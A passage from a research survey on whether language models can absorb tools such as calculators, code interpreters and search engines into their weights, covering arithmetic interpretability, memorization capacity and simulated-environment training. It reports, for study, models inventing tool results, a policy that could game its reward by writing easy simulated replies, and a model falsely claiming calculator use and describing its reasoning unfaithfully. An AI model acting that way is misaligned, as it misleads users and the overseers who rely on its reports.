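Reinforcement learning with the tools barely improved the model's unaided accuracy, but training on the rewritten rollouts raised it by more than 30 points. Training on the right answers alone reached only 52.7%, so most of the gain came from the explanations. When the model trained on the explanations alone, its accuracy with tools available fell to 62.6%, so the original rollouts were needed to preserve tool use.

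The experiment also contains a clear case of dependence on tools. Zhou and colleagues ran reinforcement learning without any imitation stage, once with tools and once without. When tested without tools, the model trained with them scored 37.2%, compared with 52.7% for the model trained without them. The tool-trained model missed improvement it would have gained by practicing without tools, though it did not fall below its starting point.

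Some procedures are harder to absorb than this. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) trained small networks on counter automata, simple machines that keep a running count. The networks easily learned the tasks with every step written out, but their ability to then do them without writing the steps varied with the task and the training method.

### Rehearsing the environment's replies

The two methods above either compare the model's imitation with a real tool or train on real outputs. *EnvACE* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses no live tools in training. Its agents handle tasks such as changing a flight booking, where a tool call can look up or alter a record. A single policy writes the tool call, then switches roles and writes the reply that the call would produce, and then chooses its next action based on that reply.

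The reward depends only on whether the finished rollout succeeds, as judged by a checking program or another language model. Every piece of text in a rollout gets the same reward, but the two roles have separate baselines. For text in role $r$, the advantage is

$$A = R - \bar R_r$$

where $R$ is the rollout's reward and $\bar R_r$ is the average reward over all text written in that role across the rollouts on the same task. Both roles update the same weights.

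Xu, Yao and colleagues tested the 8-billion-weight version on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks in retail, telecoms and air travel, with the benchmark's own tools running. The model scored 30.0% untrained and 31.2% with standard GRPO. It scored 35.5% when one policy acted and a separate policy wrote the replies, and 36.7% when a single policy did both.

Rehearsal helped, but most of the 5.5-point gain over standard GRPO appeared even when the acting policy never learned to write replies. Only the remaining 1.2 points could be evidence that the acting policy has absorbed the environment's behavior, and a difference that small could be chance. The benefit also varied with model size. At 4 billion weights, EnvACE scored 28.5% on the same benchmark and the untrained model scored 27.9%.

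A second experiment gives better support. The trained policy ran two private rehearsals, summarized what it had learned, and then made one real attempt. It scored 32.2% when the untrained model wrote the replies in rehearsal and 38.0% when EnvACE wrote them. The acting policy was the same in both cases, so the trained model's replies seem to have been more useful. However, each figure comes from a single run. Without rehearsal, the same policy scored 31.4% under these more random settings, compared with 36.7% in the main experiment, so some of the gain from rehearsal may only have offset the drop caused by the settings.

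The policy could have absorbed how the tools check arguments, because the prompt for the reply-writing role lists the permitted tools and the format of their arguments. Whether a call will fail because an argument is missing is therefore computation-bound. Most of the paper's examples are of this kind, including one in which the policy repairs invalid arguments before making the call. The contents of a customer's booking, however, are information-bound. The prompt can supply recorded results from real tools, with an instruction to reuse them where a call matches. Otherwise the policy has to make up something plausible.

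The reward doesn't check those inventions against a real system. A policy could raise its reward by writing replies that make the task easier, as long as the judge accepts the result. The paper warns that a rehearsed reply is a prediction, and recommends keeping real execution and verification where the consequences matter.

### Absorbing the manual

"Tool-internalized" can also describe a model that still needs all its tools. *TInR* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model to remember its tools' documentation, which explains what each tool is for and how to call it.

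One method adds a new token to the model's vocabulary for each tool. The model learns to produce the token from the tool's documentation, to reproduce the documentation from the token, and to choose the right calls for a user's request. Imitation and reinforcement learning then teach it to reason with these tokens. When asked for a Steam user's friends list, the trained model can produce the token for the friends-list tool without the tool's description in the prompt, but an outside service still has to supply the list.

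Even the tools' documentation is only partly stored in the model's weights. After the model names a tool, the software gives it that tool's documentation before it fills in the arguments. With this step, 61.3% of its tool calls matched the reference exactly, compared with 43.4% when it had to write the whole call at once.

The method works well for handling large collections of tools. With 200 to 500 tools, the model processed about 9 requests a minute, compared with 2 to 5 for a model that read the documentation in its prompt. When the researchers reworded the tools' names and descriptions, exact matches fell only to 58.3%, probably because the model could still consult the current documentation before filling in the arguments. New tools required more training. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses "internalizing" in the same limited sense,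 for a fixed industrial catalog of tools.

### Telling absorption from imitation

A model that has learned to write tool outputs will write them whether or not they are right. The table in the chart example looks equally convincing with 50 or 52 in its last row. The Tool-to-Self similarity of 0.783 doesn't measure how often the model gets such values right on new images, because it comes from training rollouts and gives credit for partial matches.

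Zhou and colleagues tested this more directly. They took 1,000 image queries that the model had not trained on, removed the tools, and asked the model to produce the output in the tool's format. They then compared its answers with the real tool's outputs, every one of which two people had checked. As training on the rewritten rollouts progressed, average similarity rose from 45.6 to 61.6 out of 100, and tool-free accuracy rose too. This is good evidence that the model absorbed part of what the tools do, because better guessing on multiple-choice questions would not improve the distances and outlines it produces.

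The scale is generous, though. For distances, the score is $e^{-\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average relative error. A model that is off by 50% on every distance still scores $e^{-0.5}$, or 61 out of 100. Partial credit makes sense for perception, where the tools themselves make errors, but it would hide serious failures in a model meant to replace a calculator or a code interpreter.

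Exact matching is a stricter test. *CWM* (2025) describes a language model trained on records of running Python programs, which list the value of every variable after each line. More than 96% of the intermediate states it predicted matched the real ones exactly. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, found that 85.0% of the same model's final outputs were right on CruxEval-O, a set of short Python programs. Final outputs are the better measure of whether the model can replace the Python interpreter, because a single wrong state can make everything after it wrong.

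Rahmani also varied the kind of data while keeping the structure of the programs fixed. The model got all 70 programs right when they applied five operations in a row to numbers, lists and other data that weren't text strings. With strings, it got 75% of programs with two operations right and 25% of those with five. It had averaged 95.3% on the same string operations one at a time. If errors were independent, it would get five in a row right about 79% of the time, so occasional errors on single operations don't fully explain the drop.

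Rahmani attributes the problem to tokenization. The same characters can become different tokens depending on their neighbors, so a search for a short string inside a longer one may fail. The wrong outputs were often well formed, and someone who tested only numbers and lists might have concluded that the model had absorbed the interpreter. A test therefore needs new combinations of operations as well as new inputs, and it needs to report results by type.

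An imperfect imitation of a tool can still be useful. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trained models to predict what programs would output, then used the predictions to choose among several candidate programs, which improved correctness by up to 5.5%. This works if the predictions are right often enough to favor the better program, which requires much less accuracy than replacing the interpreter would.

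The third check is to remove the tool and ask questions that nobody could answer without it. If the model still gives a confident value, it is imitating. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote 296 such questions for *The Reasoning Trap*, including one about the current time in a village, and gave the model no tools. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model invented a tool or its result on 34.8% of the questions. After reinforcement learning with tools, it did so on 90.2%, even though it had become better at using real tools.

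Yin and colleagues blame the reasoning written before each tool call more than reinforcement learning itself, because a version trained to call tools without it reached only 41.4%. But that version's reward on the training task rose only from 0.22 to 0.28, compared with 0.45 for the version that reasoned first, so it may have invented less partly because training had changed it less.

The software around the model can distort this kind of test. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 failed runs by commercial models in which no tool call was executed. In 462 of them, the model wrote a call and a final answer in the same piece of text, and the software accepted the answer without running the tool. The model stated a result it had not received, but the software also prevented it from receiving one.

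The test's instructions also matter. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested models whose tool calls went through but returned nothing usable. Changes to the prompt reduced invented values only if they named an alternative to answering. A fair test with the tool removed should therefore tell the model that it may report a value as unavailable. A model that has absorbed a chart reader should still read the chart, but report the time in the village as unavailable.

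## How well can a network do arithmetic in its weights?

Language models can add short numbers in their weights quite accurately, but they become unreliable as the numbers get longer. Multiplication is much harder for them than addition. Because a calculator helps by doing computation, the open questions are what the network can compute on its own and what training can teach it to compute. Researchers have studied both by looking inside models that add and multiply.

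Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one token's position to another, and groups of artificial neurons transform the information at each position. If the answer to a sum is a single token, the network must compute it in one pass through the layers, without writing out intermediate results.

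### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traces how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers broke the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns that respond to a recognizable property of the input or output, and mapped how the features influence each other.

The network computes 36 + 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 57 activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit exactly. A feature for numbers ending in 9 activates one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

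The estimate can be off by a few units and still lead to the right answer, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. An estimate of 92 favors 95 over 85, but an estimate of 89 would favor 85, making the answer wrong by ten. This is a simplification, since each path raises the scores of many possible answers at once. The model combines 6 and 9 by lookup, using a memorized addition table for single digits.

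The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. Its answer described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the model's internal activity showed the same two paths as before. The researchers think the model learned to describe addition from texts in which people explain it, and learned to do addition separately during training.

The mismatch also appears outside addition. When asked for the cosine of 23,423, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. When the prompt included a person's suggested answer, the model worked backward from that answer to choose an intermediate value. For the square root of 0.64, however, its written steps did match its internal ones. So if a model without its calculator writes out plausible working and a right answer, it may or may not have reached the answer that way. To find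 out, a researcher has to look inside the model or change the working and see whether the answer changes too.

The lookup for 6 and 9 also operates where there is no plus sign. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995, which is 36 plus the year before the journal's founding, 1959. When the researchers replaced this lookup feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A model would be unlikely to call a calculator here, because the text contains no explicit sum. Some arithmetic is therefore worth having in the weights even if a calculator is always available.

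### A helix and a bag of rules

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models with 6 to 8 billion weights. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. They found that the internal state for a number $a$ lies close to a generalized helix:

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

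The periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the matrix $C$ places the nine values in the model's much larger internal state. Each cosine and sine pair works like a dial. On the dial with period 10, one unit is 36 degrees, so the number 36 sits at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, the same position as 180, which stands for 5. On the dial with period 100, the angles are 129.6 and 212.4 degrees. They add up to 342, which stands for 95.

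To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced parts of its internal state. For example, they could give it 20 + 59, swap the state for 20 with the fitted helix for 36, and measure how far the score of 95 rose. The average rise was 7.21 with the fitted helix and 8.34 with the model's real state, so the nine values contain most of the information the model uses. The helix captured even more of the effect when the model subtracted 23 (7.05 of 7.45), but less on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5 (5.16 of 7.86).

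*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes some of the same models quite differently. It reports that many individual neurons act as simple rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns in the numbers, and together they give 158 the highest score. In Llama3-8B, such rules described 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

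When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one kind of rule, accuracy on the problems that the rule applies to fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Other rules still supported the right answer. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorized list of answers. Problems that the model got wrong had slightly more applicable rules on average than problems it got right, but those rules gave the right answer less support in total.

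The two accounts probably describe the same mechanism at different levels. A model that stores numbers on dials still needs neurons to read them, and a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 would read the dial with period 10. Anthropic's two paths also fit both descriptions. But all these experiments used numbers short enough to fit in one or two tokens, so none shows a procedure that works for numbers of any length, as a calculator's does.

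### What happens with longer numbers

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested models on addition at every length from 1 to 100 digits, with 100 problems at each length, and asked for only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew for every model without a code tool, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most already made some errors at 20 digits. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the errors are informative because most follow two patterns.

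In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted by a digit or more, so it might answer 555,555 + 123,456 with the sum of 5,555,550 and 123,456. Tokenization is a likely cause. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three from the left, so 1,234,567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. The token 123 stands for 1,230,000 in that number but for 123,000 in 123,456. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group at the end.

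In a close carry error, the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. A person adding on paper works from the right and meets each carry as it arises, but a model that writes its answer from the left has to account for a carry before writing any of the columns that determine it. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found a matching pattern in models' internal states, which form a cluster for each digit and are arranged within each cluster by the incoming carry. Errors are common between clusters.

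The two patterns cover 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Carry errors in close cases, where a column adds up to 9 or 10, seem largely independent of one another. If a model gets each close case wrong with probability $p$, it gets all $n$ close cases in a sum right with probability $(1-p)^n$. About 19% of columns in random sums are close cases, so a sum of two 100-digit numbers has about 19 of them. An error rate of 1% on each would leave $0.99^{19}$, or 83%, of such sums free of these carry errors.

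Multiplication fails sooner. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy through 8-digit multiplication, that smaller models collapsed at 4 digits, and that all of them failed at 15. Two 8-digit numbers have 64 pairs of digits to multiply, and two 15-digit numbers have 225. If a model had an independent 1% chance of error on each pair, it would get 53% of the 8-digit products right and 10% of the 15-digit ones. A small, constant error rate could therefore explain much of the decline.

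### Why multiplication is hard to learn

Small networks can fail to learn multiplication during training. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on 80,800 products of two 4-digit numbers in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* It got about 1% of new products right, and a 12-layer version did no better.

To see what the network has to learn, number the digits of the factors $a$ and $b$ from the right, starting at zero. Digit $c_k$ of the product comes from

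$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j, \qquad \hat c_k = s_k + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor \hat c_k / 10 \rfloor$$

where $r_k$ is the carry and $r_{-1}$ is zero. Take 8331 × 5015, which is 41,779,965. The thousands digit needs four products, 8 × 5, 3 × 1, 3 × 0 and 1 × 5, which add up to 48. The carry from the hundreds is 1, so $\hat c_3$ is 49, the digit is 9 and the next carry is 4. But that incoming carry itself depends on all the products further right. The middle digits therefore depend on many parts of the input at once, while the first and last digits depend mostly on a few.

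The network first learned the leftmost digit and the two rightmost, then the hundreds digit. It never learned the four middle digits. Bai and colleagues conclude that it had settled into a solution that reduces the error quickly but lacks the connections those digits need.

The same small network learned to multiply accurately when trained in either of two other ways. In the first, each example initially included the written partial products and running totals. Training removed eight tokens of this working at each stage until only the problem and the answer remained, and the network then got 100% right. Its first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer collected the relevant ones. In the second, the examples never included written working, but an extra loss trained the network to predict $\hat c_k$ internally at each digit,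 and it reached 99%.

A calculator returns only the final answer, so a model trained to write its outputs would learn from problems and answers alone, much as the failed network did. To absorb multiplication, the model may need training on intermediate steps that the calculator doesn't show.

That might be too pessimistic for large models. Bai and colleagues say that scaling does not help, but they also cite earlier work in which a fine-tuned model with 2 billion weights reached 95%. The difficulty also depends on how the problem is formatted. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that when a space came before each digit of the answer, a small transformer learned an explicit internal code for the carry and used the space to hold it. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing numbers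 in a line. When the digit products are laid out in a grid, each step of long multiplication needs only nearby values, and a network with 321 weights is enough. That network is designed specifically for multiplication, though, so it is close to being a calculator.

### Does code reach answers that text can't?

A larger model may still need an outside tool for computation, even if training can put a good multiplier into a two-layer network. Lin and Xu (2025) argue in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* that some solutions are out of reach without one.

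The support of a model is the set of rollouts to which it gives a probability above zero. Earlier theory holds that reinforcement learning can change the probabilities of rollouts in this set but cannot add new ones. Since a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, the empirical support is more useful. It contains only rollouts with a probability of at least some threshold $\varepsilon$.

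Lin and Xu then imagine a tool that returns a random string of $m$ bits for each new input, and the same string whenever that input recurs. A model that can call the tool gets the string in one step, while a model without it has to guess and succeeds with probability $2^{-m}$. For a large enough $m$, the rollout falls below the threshold without the tool and stays above it with the tool. The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on calculators. Nothing in the input determines the random string, so the tool's help is information-bound, and the proof applies better to a search engine or a private database.

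Their other argument does concern computation. They count two rollouts as the same strategy if they use the same core algorithm. A strategy is in the feasible support under a budget of $B$ tokens if the model can produce at least one rollout that uses it and fits the budget. A program that loops over $n$ cases takes about the same number of tokens whether $n$ is ten or ten million, but written reasoning that goes through the cases one by one grows with $n$. So for any budget, there is a problem size at which the program fits and the written reasoning does not.

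In one of their examples, the task is to count the pairs $(m, n)$, with both numbers up to 100, that allow a certain kind of polygon. The model reduced the geometry to an equation, then wrote a short program that tested all 10,000 pairs and returned 940. Writing out the same tests at 20 tokens per pair would take 200,000 tokens, and the models in the experiment had a limit of 16,384.

A network can compute without writing anything, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with 36 + 59, but it can do only a limited amount of work per token, so a fixed budget of tokens still limits the number of steps. A text-only model may still be able to solve a problem that seems to need more steps if there is a shortcut. For example, adding the whole numbers from 1 to ten million takes a loop ten million steps, but the formula $n(n+1)/2$ gives the answer in one line. Lin and Xu would count the formula as a different strategy,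 so their theorem can be true of the loop even if a text-only model gets the answer.

The argument is therefore strong for long searches with no shortcut but weak for most calculator calls. Even multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes only 400 single-digit products, which would fit in 8,000 tokens at 20 tokens each.

Lin and Xu also compared an 8-billion-weight model trained with a Python interpreter to a text-only model. If the interpreter only prevented slips, the text-only model should catch up when given many attempts. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 on two years of the AIME contest and on 512 very hard competition problems from Omni-MATH.

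| Benchmark | Attempts | With interpreter (%) | Text only (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 78.3 | 63.3 | 15.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 256 | 96.7 | 90.0 | 6.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 68.4 | 51.8 | 16.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 96.7 | 86.7 | 10.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 1 | 51.3 | 35.9 | 15.4 |
| Omni-MATH | 256 | 82.0 | 68.4 | 13.7 |

On AIME 2024 the text-only model closed more than half of the gap, leaving a difference of two problems out of 30. On the harder problems it closed very little of the gap, which supports the theory. However, the text-only model appears to be the original Qwen3-8B, while the other model had further reinforcement learning as well as the interpreter, so some of the gap may come from the extra training. The interpreter also seemed to help on the problems least suited to computation, by about 9 points at 256 attempts. That gain doesn't obviously follow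 from the argument about token use, so it may also come from the extra training.

### Does a model have to memorize every sum?

A second theoretical argument concerns memory. In *T1*, a method for checking the answers of small language models with tools, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) consider a model that has to judge whether $a + b = c$ is true, where $a$ and $b$ can be any whole numbers from 0 to $M-1$. They measure how much information the trained weights $\theta$ contain about the training examples $X$, given the distribution $P$ that the examples come from. Their bound is

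$$I(X;\theta \mid P) = \Omega(M^3)$$

This means the information grows at least in proportion to $M^3$, because there are about $2M^3$ possible statements, with $M$ choices for $a$, $M$ for $b$ and about $2M$ for $c$. With numbers below 1,000, that is about 2 billion statements. If the model can send the statement to a checker, the weights need no information about the examples, and the bound falls to zero.

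The argument makes sense as a description of memorizing a table, although even a table could be much smaller. A table of the correct sum for each pair $(a, b)$ has $M^2$ entries, or one million for numbers below 1,000, and is enough to check every statement about those sums.

The larger problem is that addition follows a rule. Kang and colleagues get zero for the model with a checker because its weights can be the same whatever examples it trained on. The same would be true if a training procedure always produced a network whose weights carry out schoolbook addition. That network would make no errors, and its weights would contain no information about the particular examples. So the cubic bound cannot hold for every way of learning addition. It describes a learner that has to store the cases because it hasn't found the rule. Kang and colleagues call their setting simplified and idealized.

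Small transformers can learn something like the rule for addition. There are about 10 billion pairs of 5-digit numbers, far too many for a small network to store every answer. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) reports that transformers with more than three attention heads learned the task well, and attributes their success to schoolbook steps: adding a pair of digits, detecting a carry and passing the carry on.

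An experiment in the *T1* paper also counts against the memory explanation. Kang and colleagues asked two Llama models to check calculations with 3 to 10 three-digit numbers, reasoning step by step. The 1-billion-weight model got much worse as the calculations grew longer, while the 3-billion-weight model stayed about as accurate. With ten numbers there are around $10^{30}$ possible calculations, so the larger model cannot have had a table of them and must have worked through the steps more reliably. Letting the small model write and run code removed most of its decline. The tool is therefore useful in practice, but more because it makes calculation reliable than because it reduces what the model has to store.

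### A thousand operations in a row

Reliability matters because a long calculation fails if any step fails. If each of $n$ operations succeeds independently with probability $q$, they all succeed with probability $q^n$.

| Accuracy per operation | 10 operations | 100 operations | 1,000 operations |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

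A model that gets 99.9% of single sums right would look almost perfect on a test of them, but it would complete only 37% of 1,000-step calculations without an error. To complete 99% of them, it could make only about one error in 100,000 operations. Llama3.1-8B, which gets 98.0% of two-digit sums right, would get 100 in a row right about 13% of the time.

Real errors are only partly independent. The close carry errors that Bie and colleagues found mostly fit the formula, but misalignment depends on the length of the numbers and will tend to recur in the same kind of problem. If a model's errors fall on a few hard cases, its accuracy will be higher than the table suggests on calculations that avoid those cases and lower on calculations full of them. A model can also repair some errors by checking its work, but it may miss them if the check relies on the same faulty arithmetic.

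A model with a tool can still make mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was far more accurate than the other models on long sums, and usually used short Python programs. Its remaining errors occurred when it failed to run code or copied the result wrongly. If a model made 1,000 calls to a calculator and copied each result with 99.9% accuracy, it would still copy all of them correctly only about 37% of the time. With a code interpreter, it can write one program that performs all 1,000 operations and copy a single result. It still has to write the program correctly, but the number of steps where it can make a mistake no longer grows with the number of operations.

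## How much of a search engine can a model store in its weights?

A model's weights can store a very large number of facts and the skill of choosing good search queries. Answering a question by search often also requires recent information and a source to cite. The weights can't store facts from after training ended, and they can't replace a document that a reader can open.

### How many weights a fact takes

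A model's size limits how many facts it can recall without a tool. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) proves this for facts that consist of a name, an attribute and a value, such as Thierry de Sienne, birthplace, Germany. (The paper appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*.) A model can answer "Germany" directly from its weights, or it can query a database for the birthplace and copy the result into its answer.

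The limit comes from counting. A model with $P$ weights of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{bP}$ different settings. Suppose there are $N$ names, and attribute $a$ has $V_a$ possible values. The number of possible sets of facts is then $\left(\prod_a V_a\right)^N$. Each set needs its own setting of the weights, because one setting gives only one answer to each question. Therefore

$$P \ge \frac{N}{b} \sum_a \log_2 V_a$$

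Houliston and colleagues tested this on invented biographies, each giving a person's birthplace (7 possibilities), birth date (16,800), address (213) and occupation (100). The base-2 logarithms of these numbers add up to about 31.2 bits per person, or an average of 7.8 bits per fact. Earlier experiments suggest that a language model stores about 2 bits per weight, so it would need at least 3.9 weights per fact, and twice as many weights for twice as many people.

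A model that can query a database doesn't need more weights to answer questions about more people. Houliston and colleagues construct a transformer with at most eight layers that recognizes the attribute in the question, writes the matching start of the query, copies the person's name, and later copies the value the database returns. None of these steps requires knowledge of the person. The model does need more weights as the number of attributes grows, because it has to recognize each one.

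The facts still take up room, but in the database. The construction assumes fixed wording for every question and a database that always returns the right value. People ask a web search engine vague questions, and it returns pages that may be irrelevant or wrong, so a model needs some knowledge of its own to use it well. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

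### From memorizing to querying

Houliston and colleagues trained transformers with 2,000 to 600,000 weights from scratch to find the smallest that could recall 95% of a set of facts. Without a database, each additional fact took about 8.1 weights, or just under 1 bit per weight, which is about half the earlier estimate. With a database, the required size rose at first, then stopped growing at around 1,000 facts.

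When the trained models were given new databases, those trained on fewer than 1,000 facts did worse than a program that gives the same reply to every question, while those trained on more facts could query the databases reliably. With little data, the models had memorized particular facts even though a database was available. With more data, they had learned the general procedure. All of them learned from written examples rather than from a reward, so the same threshold may not appear in reinforcement learning.

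Related facts took less space to store. In another experiment, some of a person's attributes depended on the family name and the rest were random. The more the family name determined, the fewer weights the models needed. If five relatives share an address, a model can store one address and the rule that the family lives together. Sums are an extreme case, since one rule determines all of them, but a model can't work out a stranger's birth date from anything else it knows.

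Adding facts to a finished model can damage its other abilities. Houliston and colleagues fine-tuned models with 135 million to 8 billion weights on 500 to 50,000 of the invented facts, then tested them on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. Scores fell as the number of facts grew, especially for the smaller models, but the larger models' scores also fell beyond about 10,000 facts. Models that learned to query a database kept almost all of their ability, and learned the format of the calls in fewer than 20 training steps.

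Limited capacity can't be the main reason for the damage, though they partly blame it. The 50,000 facts contain about 390,000 bits. At 2 bits per weight, even the smallest model has room for 270 million bits, so the facts would take up less than 0.2% of it. More likely, fine-tuning on only these facts changed weights that other abilities rely on. Mixing ordinary text into the training might prevent much of the damage.

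### A rough estimate of capacity

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured capacity by training models on random data, which contains no patterns to generalize from. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. The table uses this figure and the two lower ones to estimate how many 7.8-bit facts a model could hold if it stored nothing else.

| Bits per weight | Facts in 8 billion weights | Facts in 1 trillion weights |
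|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.96 (Houliston and colleagues' small models) | 1.0 billion | 123 billion |
| 2 (earlier experiments) | 2.1 billion | 256 billion |
| 3.6 (Morris and colleagues) | 3.7 billion | 461 billion |

A real model will hold far fewer facts, because it also needs its weights for language and reasoning and must be trained on a fact many times to learn it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites an estimate that memorizing all of Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

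A search engine also stores the text of pages, which takes much more room. Suppose a page has 1,000 words, or about 6,000 characters, and needs one bit per character once the predictable parts of the language are removed. At 3.6 bits per weight, 8 billion weights could hold at most 4.8 million such pages, and a trillion could hold 600 million. Search engines index many billions of pages. A large model could plausibly hold most of the facts that people commonly look up, but only a small fraction of the web's text.

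Li measured how slowly recall improves with model size by testing open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of weights, so each equal gain required multiplying the model's size by the same factor. This is probably because models learn common facts first, so extra capacity goes to rarer facts, each of which answers fewer questions. Given a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations, even the largest model couldn't reliably name their field and one real piece of their work.

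Better training methods have barely changed this. If factual recall in models of a given size had improved as fast as reasoning, accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. We would expect this if reasoning follows rules that a model can store compactly, while obscure facts must be stored one by one.

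### Learning to search with a simulated engine

A model can learn to search without using a real search engine. In ZeroSearch, Sun and colleagues had a second language model simulate the engine during training. They first recorded queries to a real engine and the documents it returned, and used a language model to judge whether each document answered its query. They then fine-tuned the simulator to write useful or noisy documents, depending on a word in its prompt. The prompt also contains the original question and its correct answer.

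Training starts with good documents and gradually adds bad ones. At step $i$ of $m$, the probability of noisy documents is

$$p_i = p_s + \frac{4^{i/m} - 1}{3}\,(p_e - p_s)$$

where $p_s$ and $p_e$ are the starting and final probabilities. For the 7-billion-weight policies these were 0 and 0.75, so the probability was 0.25 halfway through training and rose faster after that.

The next table compares training with simulators of different sizes to training with Google. Accuracy is the average over seven question sets for a 3-billion-weight policy. Every policy used Google in the test. The cost is for about 64,000 queries and includes graphics processors for the simulator or search fees for Google, but not training the policy.

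| Engine during training | Accuracy with Google (%) | Cost of the engine |
|---|---:|---:|
| Simulator, 3 billion weights | 30.5 | $17.70 |
| Simulator, 7 billion weights | 33.5 | $35.40 |
| Simulator, 14 billion weights | 34.5 | $70.80 |
| Google | 32.8 | $586.70 |

The largest simulator did slightly better than Google at about an eighth of the cost. But it had the answer in its prompt and only needed to write something plausible around it, so the result doesn't mean that 14 billion weights contain a search engine. In one printed example, the question is who came second in the 2018 Tour de France. The "useful" documents correctly name Tom Dumoulin, the supplied answer, but put Geraint Thomas, who won the race, in third. Such documents are good enough for practicing how to write queries and read results, and the policy then applied those skills to real pages.

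### A model that writes its own search results

In *SSRL*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went further and had the policy also act as the search engine. It writes a query, then the results a search engine might return, and continues reasoning from them. The policy has no access to a real search engine and its prompt doesn't contain the answer, so any facts in the results must come from its weights. The reward is 1 for a right answer in the required format, 0.9 for a right answer in the wrong format, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise. Masking the results out of the loss improved accuracy, even though the policy had written them itself.

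Averaged over six question sets, an 8-billion-weight Llama model trained this way got 43.1% right. The better of two Search-R1 policies built on a model of the same size got 40.4% with Google. Fan and colleagues conclude that internal search consistently beats external search, but the higher average depends on one question set, Bamboogle, where self-search scored 54.4% and Search-R1 scored 36.1%. On the other five sets, self-search averaged 40.9% and Search-R1 averaged 41.3%. The two Bamboogle scores also don't seem to come from the same questions, since 54.4% fits 68 right answers out of 125, while 36.1% fits 26 out of 72 but no whole number out of 125.

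A tie is still impressive for a model with no access to documents. But most of the questions draw on Wikipedia and date from 2022 or earlier, so the model had probably seen many of the answers in pretraining. A version trained by reinforcement learning to reason without a search format averaged 36.9% on the same five sets, about 4 points lower. Writing out imaginary search results therefore seems to help a model recall what it already knows.

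After training, Fan and colleagues replaced up to three of the search results that the policies wrote themselves for each question with real ones, which shows how much information was missing from the weights.

| Model | Self-written results (%) | Up to three real results (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama, 3 billion weights | 35.2 | 41.9 |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 43.1 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 26.0 | 32.8 |
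| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 30.2 | 47.9 |

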